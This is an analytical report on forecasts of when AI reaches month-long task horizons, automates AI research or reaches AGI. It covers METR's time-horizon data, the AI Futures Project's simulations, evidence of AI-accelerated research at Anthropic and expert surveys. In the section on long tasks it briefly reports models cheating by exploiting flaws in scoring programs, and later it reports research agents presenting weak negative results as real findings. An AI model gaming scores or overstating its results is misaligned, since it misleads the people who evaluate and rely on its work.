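Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to estimate when AI would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month because new employees typically take about that long to learn enough about a company to be useful, and an AI that could do month-long tasks might learn a job the same way. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They noted that the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 would bring the date forward to 2027 or earlier.

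With newer figures, the same calculation starts in March 2026 from a horizon of 16 hours at 50% success. A working month of 167 hours is 10.4 times longer, or 3.4 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times longer, or 7 doublings. For 80% success, Naam gives Mythos Preview a horizon of four hours. The dates in the table assume that the horizon doubles every four months or every seven months, and they are calculations rather than forecasts by METR or anyone else.

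| Target | Success rate | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 50% | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | March 2028 |
| Working year | 50% | 7.0 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| Working month | 80% | 5.4 | End of 2027 | May 2029 |
| Working year | 80% | 9.0 | March 2029 | June 2031 |

If the 80% horizon was actually three hours, the dates in the last two rows become two or three months later, but every date still falls before the end of 2031. Even if the horizon doubles only every seven months, it reaches a month more than a year before the central estimate made in 2025, because models have since improved faster than the old trend.

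If task length doubled every four months, 16 hours in March would have become about 45 hours by September. If it doubled every seven months, it would have reached about 29. Astra's task length of about a working week, or 40 hours, is closer to the faster pace, but the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

The dates depend far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. Kwa and colleagues started from o1, a late-2024 model with a horizon of 39 minutes, and calculated that a month-long horizon was 4.8 years away at the past rate. If o1's true horizon had been half as long, the wait would have grown by 0.6 years, but a doubling time twice as long would have added another 4.8. Supporters can therefore concede that METR's horizons are several times too long and still expect month-long tasks this decade, but a slowdown would weaken their case much more.

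### Four drivers of the trend

Todd attributes recent progress to pretraining, reinforcement learning, the computation a model uses when it answers, and the software around the model. He expects these four developments to continue for some years.

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the computation used to train the leading language models grew by a factor of at least 10,000 between GPT-2 and early 2025. They were unsure whether companies could increase it by many more factors of ten within five years, and they expected limits on computing power to slow the growth of the time horizon somewhat. Better algorithms, which get the same result from less computation, would partly offset that slowdown.

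Reinforcement learning may explain why the horizon grew faster after 2024. Companies had only begun to use it at scale to train agents, so there may be a lot of room left, but they may equally have taken the easiest gains already. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that a big expansion of this training could bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. METR's estimate for GPT-5, released that month, fell well short of that, at a little over two hours. The extra training may have made the horizon grow somewhat faster, but it did not produce a jump.

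A model can also do more computation on each task, by reasoning longer or making several attempts. More than 80% of the successful runs in the 2025 paper cost less than a tenth of an expert's pay for the same work, so a company could spend several times more on each task and still save money. But most of the models in the paper stopped improving well before they used up the computation METR allowed them, so a larger budget helps only if newer models can use it.

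The fourth driver is the agent software, which gives a model its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it check its results. This software directly affects the measurements. GPT-4o and o3 both scored somewhat lower when METR changed testing systems. Marcus thinks that code interpreters, automatic checking and similar tools account for much of the recent advance. He takes this as evidence that making models ever larger will not extend the trend indefinitely.

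These drivers of growth are only partly independent. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning all need the same chips, so a shortage would slow all three at once. This weakens the case for continued growth, which is strongest if one driver can make up for another that stalls.

The trend could also steepen. Kwa and colleagues thought AI would take over a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, roughly Astra's level. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed, probably mostly because of its own AI.

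There is also a mathematical reason to expect the trend to steepen, if AGI is coming at all. A system that could do everything human experts can would complete tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially before AGI arrived. This doesn't show when AGI would arrive, and it means that no particular horizon, such as a month or a year, would mark its arrival.

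### Does a long horizon in software lead to AGI?

Kwa and colleagues said their forecast was of a one-month horizon on software tasks, not of an AGI that could do a month of any work. Their tasks are tidier than most jobs. A program can score them, nobody else is involved, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. The researchers rated each task's "messiness" from 0 to 16, based on features of real work such as unclear goals or limited resources. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

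Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. However, models improved just as fast on the messier half of the tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rose by 40 points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. Supporters can reasonably infer that success rates on messy work trail those on tidy work by a fixed amount and will rise with them. But the test included nothing as messy as a research paper, so it cannot establish that the pattern extends that far.

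METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measured time horizons outside programming, including in self-driving and in operating a computer's ordinary interface. METR found similar exponential growth in these domains, but the horizons themselves differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so a skill with a horizon 1,000 times shorter than software's would trail it by more than three years if horizons double every four months, and by almost six years if they double every seven.

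For its November update, METR tested models on work that depends on judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results weigh against a short timeline more than the messiness ratings do, because choosing what to investigate is a large part of research. But they come from a single point in time, so they do not measure how quickly models are improving at such work.

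An earlier METR experiment found a similar weakness in open-ended engineering. It used a task in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human effort, then gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run to improve on an already highly tuned version. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both about a year older, achieved none. METR also calculated the budget up to which each AI gives better value than a person. The highest was $3,300, and people still made better use of larger sums.

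#### Evidence from real work

AI companies have started to publish data on how well their agents perform tasks from the companies' own researchers. Naam calculates from these data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates on METR's scale for comparable models are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

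Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and they work much more slowly than people who know it. In one comparison, a maintainer fixed a problem in METR's own software in five minutes, while an outside contractor took 81. Across the problems that Kwa and colleagues compared, contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers. This difference could account for two to four of the five doublings that separate 16 minutes from METR's scale.

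A constant 33-fold gap would delay each date by 20 months at the faster pace and 35 months at the slower. The month-long horizon at 80% success would then arrive in about September 2029 or in spring 2032. More seriously, Naam claims the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is short, and researchers may give better agents harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. But if the difference in growth rates lasts, the dates in the table will be much too early for real research.

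#### Long tasks and cheating

The long tasks are a weak point in METR's measurements. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take eight hours or more. Five of those lengths come from timing people who completed the task, and the other 26 are estimates. Witkin also objects that METR's human testers are a small, biased sample of its researchers' peers.

Some of the errors understate the models' horizons. On many of the longer tasks, more than half of the human attempts failed, and METR uses only successful attempts to set a task's length. When Kwa and colleagues applied the method to the human participants, they got a horizon of about an hour and a half, which they considered too low because METR's pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early on hard tasks. ErnestScribbler found that taking the failed attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

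Models sometimes cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, then several people review them and correct the scores. These decisions matter most for the strongest models. If a model fails only a handful of long tasks, its 50% time horizon depends on those failures, so counting a few doubtful runs as successes could lengthen the estimate enormously.

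#### Half the time and nearly always

Marcus objects that 50% is a low standard for a technology whose main problem is reliability. The horizon formula gives a rough estimate of how much a higher standard would shorten the horizon. Horizons of 16 hours at 50% and four hours at 80% imply a β of 1. On that curve, the model would reach 95% success only on tasks of about 50 minutes, and 99% on tasks of about ten minutes. A month-long horizon at 99% would be ten doublings away, arriving in July 2029 if each doubling takes four months, or January 2032 if each takes seven. These estimates extrapolate the curve well beyond the data. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, with almost no errors in them.

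METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, so it expects higher standards to follow the same trend. If so, requiring more reliability would delay the dates but not stop progress. Supporters can add that a 50% success rate may be enough when checking takes little effort, because a user can discard the failures and try again. Retrying only helps on tasks where a model sometimes succeeds, though, and GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. A model that always failed at a third of the tasks in an occupation would miss the Forecasting Research Institute's 90% threshold for AGI.

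## A model in which AI speeds up AI research

Extending METR's trend line assumes that AI research will continue at roughly its recent pace. But AI companies now use their own models for much of this research. If the models make the work faster, better models will arrive sooner and speed up the research again. The detailed forecasts that predict AGI soonest rely on this feedback loop.

The best-known forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research come from the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In 2025 they published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. At the end of 2025 they replaced the calculations behind it with a new simulation, the AI Futures Model, and they have revised its forecasts several times since.

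### From computing power to an automated coder

The simulation tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI model with the efficiency of the software. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, effective compute doubles, even with no new chips.

The forecasters first estimate how fast computing power and the number of human researchers will grow. The simulation then repeats four steps:

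1. Human engineers and AI agents together produce a certain amount of code.
2. With more code, researchers can try more ideas and improve the software faster, though computing power and their own judgement still limit them.
3. Better software and additional chips raise effective compute.
4. AI trained with more effective compute takes over a larger share of the coding, so the next round begins with more code.

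The first milestone is the *automated coder*. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Nobody has seen an automated coder, so the forecasters have to guess how much effective compute it would take. They choose something they can measure today, extend its trend, and decide what level an automated coder would reach. The measure they used at first was METR's 80% time horizon.

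In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change to how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6. A simple calculation of the effect starts, as before, from a four-hour horizon in March 2026, counts a working year as 2,000 hours, and uses Kokotajlo's two estimates of the doubling time, from before and after the update.

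| Horizon required | Doublings needed | At 5.5 months each | At 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three working years | 10.6 | January 2031 | September 2029 |
| One working year | 9.0 | April 2030 | March 2029 |

Dividing the requirement by three removes only 1.6 doublings and brings the date forward by six to nine months. Shortening the doubling time brings it forward by more than a year. Kokotajlo changed both, and his median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland shortened his estimate of the doubling time to 4.5 months, and his median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's dates are earlier than those in the table because progress in the simulation speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

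### The objection to shrinking doublings

How much the doublings speed up is a matter of dispute. In 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the mathematics behind *AI 2027*, aimed at the earlier model. One version of that model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, the time needed for n doublings is then

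d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This never exceeds 10d, however large n becomes. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its length today. An AI that starts with a four-hour horizon needs about 31 months to reach a horizon of one working year. An AI that starts at one minute, which is 240 times shorter, needs about 42 months. It gets there 11 months after the first AI because each doubling is faster than the last. If every doubling took five months, it would get there more than three years after the first.

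The early date therefore depended mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and little on what AI could currently do. titotal also objected that the curve fitted METR's past measurements poorly. Lifland accepted some corrections. In July 2025 he moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of these corrections and partly because METR had just found that AI tools were slowing experienced programmers down.

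The authors still expect some acceleration, since the horizon would have to become infinite before AGI arrived, but this doesn't settle when the doubling time starts to shrink or by how much. By August 2026 they had largely conceded this. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists among the method's "huge weaknesses" that people disagree strongly about the curve and get vastly different dates as a result. It adds that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

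### Coding uplift

They prefer to replace it with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at an AI company. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track the uplift minus 1 and assume that this quantity doubles at a steady rate. In August, Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

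The table changes one estimate at a time.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift required | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

All five dates fall within two years of one another, so this method depends less on a guessed threshold than the time horizon does. Its main weakness is its inputs. An uplift of 4 is the average that Anthropic's employees reported in an internal survey in April. A METR study of programmers found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR had earlier found that the models of early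 2025 slowed programmers down, but newer ones speed them up.

The evidence for the doubling time is even weaker. Anthropic's surveys put the uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later, which implies a doubling every two months. But the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a different kind of average. The authors lengthen the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the model in the later survey was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthens it to five months out of respect for colleagues who think progress is slower.

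The AI Futures Project also uses AI company revenue as a third way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. However, he chose the parameters for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is some reassurance that no single trend drives the result, but agreement between three separate groups would be much stronger evidence.

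### From automated coder to top expert

An automated coder could write any program a researcher asked for, but it would not be AGI, because people might still have to decide which programs were worth writing. The simulation therefore adds *research taste*, the judgement used to choose experiments and interpret results. The authors assume that taste improves as effective compute grows, and that a multiplier of about four separates a median researcher's taste from the best researcher's.

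When AI's taste and coding are both good enough, the company reaches the *superhuman AI researcher*. At roughly that point, it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The loop then needs no human researchers, and the simulation continues to *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the authors' definition of AGI. It demands more skill than the Forecasting Research Institute's definition but sets no limit on cost.

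These later stages could be quick or slow. At the start of 2026, Lifland's median was early 2032 for the automated coder and January 2035 for TED-AI, a gap of about three years. In August the authors added a delay that the simulation had left out. A better training method can't speed up AI research until the company has used it to train a new model, which takes time. The delay makes a very fast takeoff less likely.

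The simulation also does not let AI design better chips or build factories faster, which would shorten a long takeoff. Brendan Halstead, the third author, adjusts by hand for omissions in both directions. He sets a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of his simulated futures, and in many he caps slow takeoffs at two, five or ten years. These adjustments are sensible, but they make the published dates partly a matter of personal judgement.

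The authors also clarified in August that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasts would not apply if a government banned AI development or companies agreed to limit it.

### How *AI 2027* has turned out

*AI 2027* follows one path out of many because a scenario has to give each event a date. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, which makes it closer to a most likely path than to a median forecast. The overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, was 2030 when the scenario came out. The year in the title is therefore not the year by which the authors jointly thought AGI was as likely as not.

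The scenario's detail makes it unusually easy to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the growth of each measurable quantity with the growth they had predicted. Overall, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65% figure groups predictions by category, and counting every prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

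By August 2026 the authors' estimate had risen to 70–90%. Progress may have caught up somewhat, but they had also dropped some old predictions from the comparison, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

The scenario did well on the automation of coding in early 2026 and on the lead of American companies over Chinese ones. It put that lead at about six months, and a later analysis put it at seven. It did badly on Chinese politics. In the scenario, the government merges the country's AI projects into one by mid-2026, but this has not happened. The authors consider their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error, because the survey they chose to track it has shown no rise.

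In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, without allowing for slower growth in chips and staff. They graded their own work and chose the measures, but even the harshest of these scores puts their path within the five-year window. If this pace continues, the scenario will have been far more accurate than forecasts that were decades too slow. However, the first year and a half mainly tested its predictions about the rise of coding agents, and its most extraordinary claims concern what happens after coding is automated.

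### What the companies report

Everything beyond that point depends on whether AI speeds up AI research. The companies say it does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it. Anthropic had said in a June post, *When AI builds itself*, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May.

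OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. People still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but this target is only weak evidence of when it will succeed.

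The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and nothing else gets faster, instant programming would only double her pace. The best ideas may also be scarce. In a discussion of a post by Kwa, one participant described teams that use AI to test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Such a team could produce several times as much code while its progress increased much less.

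In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which suggested that the loop was still weak. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was much less definite. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

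### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR read both versions as part of the first detailed outside investigation of the question. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

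The investigation lasted 11 weeks, from August to October. The researchers interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models. The main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

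The calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The evidence for a lasting speedup depends a good deal on unreleased models. Zvi points out that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the data from public models alone.

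Showing that progress sped up is easier than showing that AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. This estimate rests partly on interviews and staff polls. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier.

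Reports like these are a poor measure of research speed. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey, because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty people have in judging their own productivity. The 12-fold figure also seems inconsistent with a doubling of the overall pace. Both could be right if a shortage of computing power or ideas is limiting the researchers, but the employees may be overestimating.

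| Claim | Source of the figure |
|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research | Self-reported, with ratings by Anthropic's own models |
| Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code | Self-reported |
| OpenAI has an automated research intern | Self-reported, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Anthropic's staff are 12 times as productive | Employees' own estimates, which METR passed on |
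| Anthropic's benchmark progress is 1.9 times as fast | METR's calculation from Anthropic's data |
| AI causes about 80% of the acceleration | METR's judgement, partly from redacted evidence |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the result depends heavily on the analysis. Different ways of handling the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR itself notes that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, some of the apparent acceleration would be Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which could not continue for long.

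Outsiders cannot settle these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. His argument is reasonable, but without that evidence the public has to depend on METR's judgement, as METR acknowledges.

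Still, METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and the result surprised many of its staff. The result is considerably better evidence than the companies' announcements. Some acceleration at Anthropic now seems likely, and a doubling is plausible.

### The forecast for 2027

Five days after METR published its findings, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

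| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Around the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

On the authors' reading, METR's figures imply that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Progress on this measure was therefore five months ahead of *AI 2027*, whereas a few months earlier most measures had been behind it. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of the simulation had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

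The authors responded by trying several simpler methods, and by keeping only those runs of the simulation that agreed with METR.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research that Anthropic says it has automated | Late 2027 |
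| Keep only runs of the simulation with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods depend on the same few months of data from one company, so their agreement adds little evidence. In the last method, if fewer than one run in 25 reaches a speed-up of 1.7 by November, the remaining runs are those with the most extreme assumptions, and they go on to predict extreme speed. Also requiring a modest speed-up of 1.2 in May made the predicted dates later.

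METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3. If AI still accounted for 80% of that rise, the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.2. Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts the authors take seriously, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, according to Zvi. A forecaster who thought 1.7 very unlikely in August should therefore have raised their estimate somewhat towards it in November, but not treated it as a measured fact.

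Lifland and his colleagues do not rely on the simulation alone, and they warn that they published quickly and may have made mistakes. In November 2025 Lifland's median for AGI was 2035, but a year later he and his colleagues gave at least a 35% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2027. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence is strong, but swings this large suggest that next year's evidence could move them just as far in either direction. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups test influential models of this kind by challenging their assumptions and comparing their predictions with events. The error over the 1.7 shows why such a test would be useful, even though this time the model was too slow.

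In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi also takes the loop seriously but is more cautious. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and that condition has also become harder to ignore. Amodei has called on AI companies to slow down together, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have supported him, though President Trump and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang have not. The AI Futures Project itself urges a pause. If there is one, AGI will arrive later than the project predicts, but the delay won't show that the forecast was wrong.

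### Research that no program can score

METR found that Anthropic's staff were still in charge, and that most of the gain came from AI assisting them. A superhuman AI researcher would have to work without them. That requires more than speed at well-defined tasks, and AI did poorly on the best direct test of the other abilities needed.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The original authors, who had supplied the questions and spent months on them, then reviewed the results.

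The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed clearly, scoring two and one out of six overall. The agents understood the questions and proposed approaches much like the human authors', but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Within ten hours, both had given up their most ambitious aims. As instructed, they got criticism from AI reviewers, who pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished early, with more than half of the money for the model unspent.

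Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that a machine had written them, and may have favoured their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures, so one badly designed agent probably didn't cause them. But companies have released stronger models since.

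A newer test, TasteVal from P-Zero Research, provides evidence to the contrary. It measures research taste on eight tasks taken from real AI development, such as preparing training data. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 beat a baseline set by 24 human experts, at about a thirtieth of their cost, and that AI's score had been doubling roughly every three months. Partly because of this, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks fully self-improving AI is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028.

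TasteVal covers designing experiments and interpreting the results, but not choosing the problem. This does not fully explain the disagreement, because the agents in the earlier trial went wrong mainly after they had chosen a sensible approach. The newer model may really be better, or it may do well only on tasks with a clear measure of success and do worse on questions where it has to determine what counts as an answer. Repeating the trial with Opus 5.5 would help distinguish these explanations. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more papers with newer models.

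Naam found slow growth in the length of OpenAI's real research tasks, which is also well below what *AI 2027* forecasts. His finding does not directly conflict with METR's figures, because the two draw on different data. METR investigated only Anthropic and measured mainly well-defined tasks, while Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it has published less detail than OpenAI. Progress on benchmarks could have doubled in speed while messier work improved slowly. If that continues, the loop will produce systems that are superb at tasks a program can score, and people will still have to do the rest of the research.

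AI researchers were divided over this before most of the recent evidence appeared. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them from August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 17 described a similar path, from coding assistants to systems that develop AI on their own. They disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, who knew more about the newest systems but also had more incentive to believe in them.

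The interviews are better evidence of why people disagree than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to talk. They found many of them through papers on self-improving AI or recommendations from earlier participants, so people who already took the idea seriously were probably overrepresented.

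## How the wording of the question moves the date

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest-running attempt to find out what AI researchers in general expect, which interviews with 25 people cannot show. Katja Grace leads the survey at a research project called AI Impacts. She and her colleagues have run it four times since 2016 with almost identical questions. The latest round appeared in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

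Researchers now expect human-level AI much sooner than they did ten years ago. But their forecast dates moved by more than half a century when the survey team described the same event in slightly different words.

### From thousands of answers to one date

In 2016 and 2022, the survey team invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 they added four more venues and wrote to everyone whose address they could find, about 20,000 people. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to reply. The team also paid respondents to attract people with little interest in the subject.

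Each respondent answers a random selection of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. Half of them received fixed probabilities. The previous round's questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022), for example, asked people in how many years they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each.

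Grace and colleagues found that respondents given fixed probabilities and asked for years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Someone with settled beliefs should give consistent answers to both versions. Respondents were assigned a version at random, so the wording must have caused most of the difference. Perhaps a question about the next 50 years encourages people to save some probability for the later decades. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, and the published date of 2047 gives them equal weight.

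The table shows the combined date from each round and the date for full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio.

| Survey taken | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Years ahead | Even chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | After 2121 | Over 60 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 | 104 years |
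| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* originally gave 2059 as the date for HLMI, 37 years ahead. Small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved the date to 2060.

The date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years closer in a little over a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Grace and colleagues also invited a wider group of researchers in 2023, but found no notable effect from doing so. The shift therefore looks like a real change in opinion. By the end of 2024, the date had moved another five years closer.

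### Every task and every occupation

In the latest round, the even-odds date for full automation of labour was 56 years later than the date for HLMI, though the two should arrive at nearly the same time. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every task in a surgeon's job, or a shop assistant's. If anything, full automation should come slightly earlier, because some tasks do not belong to any occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, and both excluded work such as jury service, where being human is part of the job.

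Grace and colleagues call this surprising. They suggest several possible causes but do not know the actual one, and Portfolio reports that it was still unclear in the 2024 round.

Only the HLMI question assumed that no disaster would interrupt research. Respondents who expected a disaster might have given a later date for full automation. This could explain the whole gap only if respondents thought such a disaster very likely. In 2023 they gave HLMI an even chance by 2047 if science continued, and presumably a much better chance by the end of the century, but their date for an even chance of full automation was 2116.

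The earlier questions may also have affected respondents' answers about full automation. Respondents had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. If so, they gave the later date more careful thought than the earlier one.

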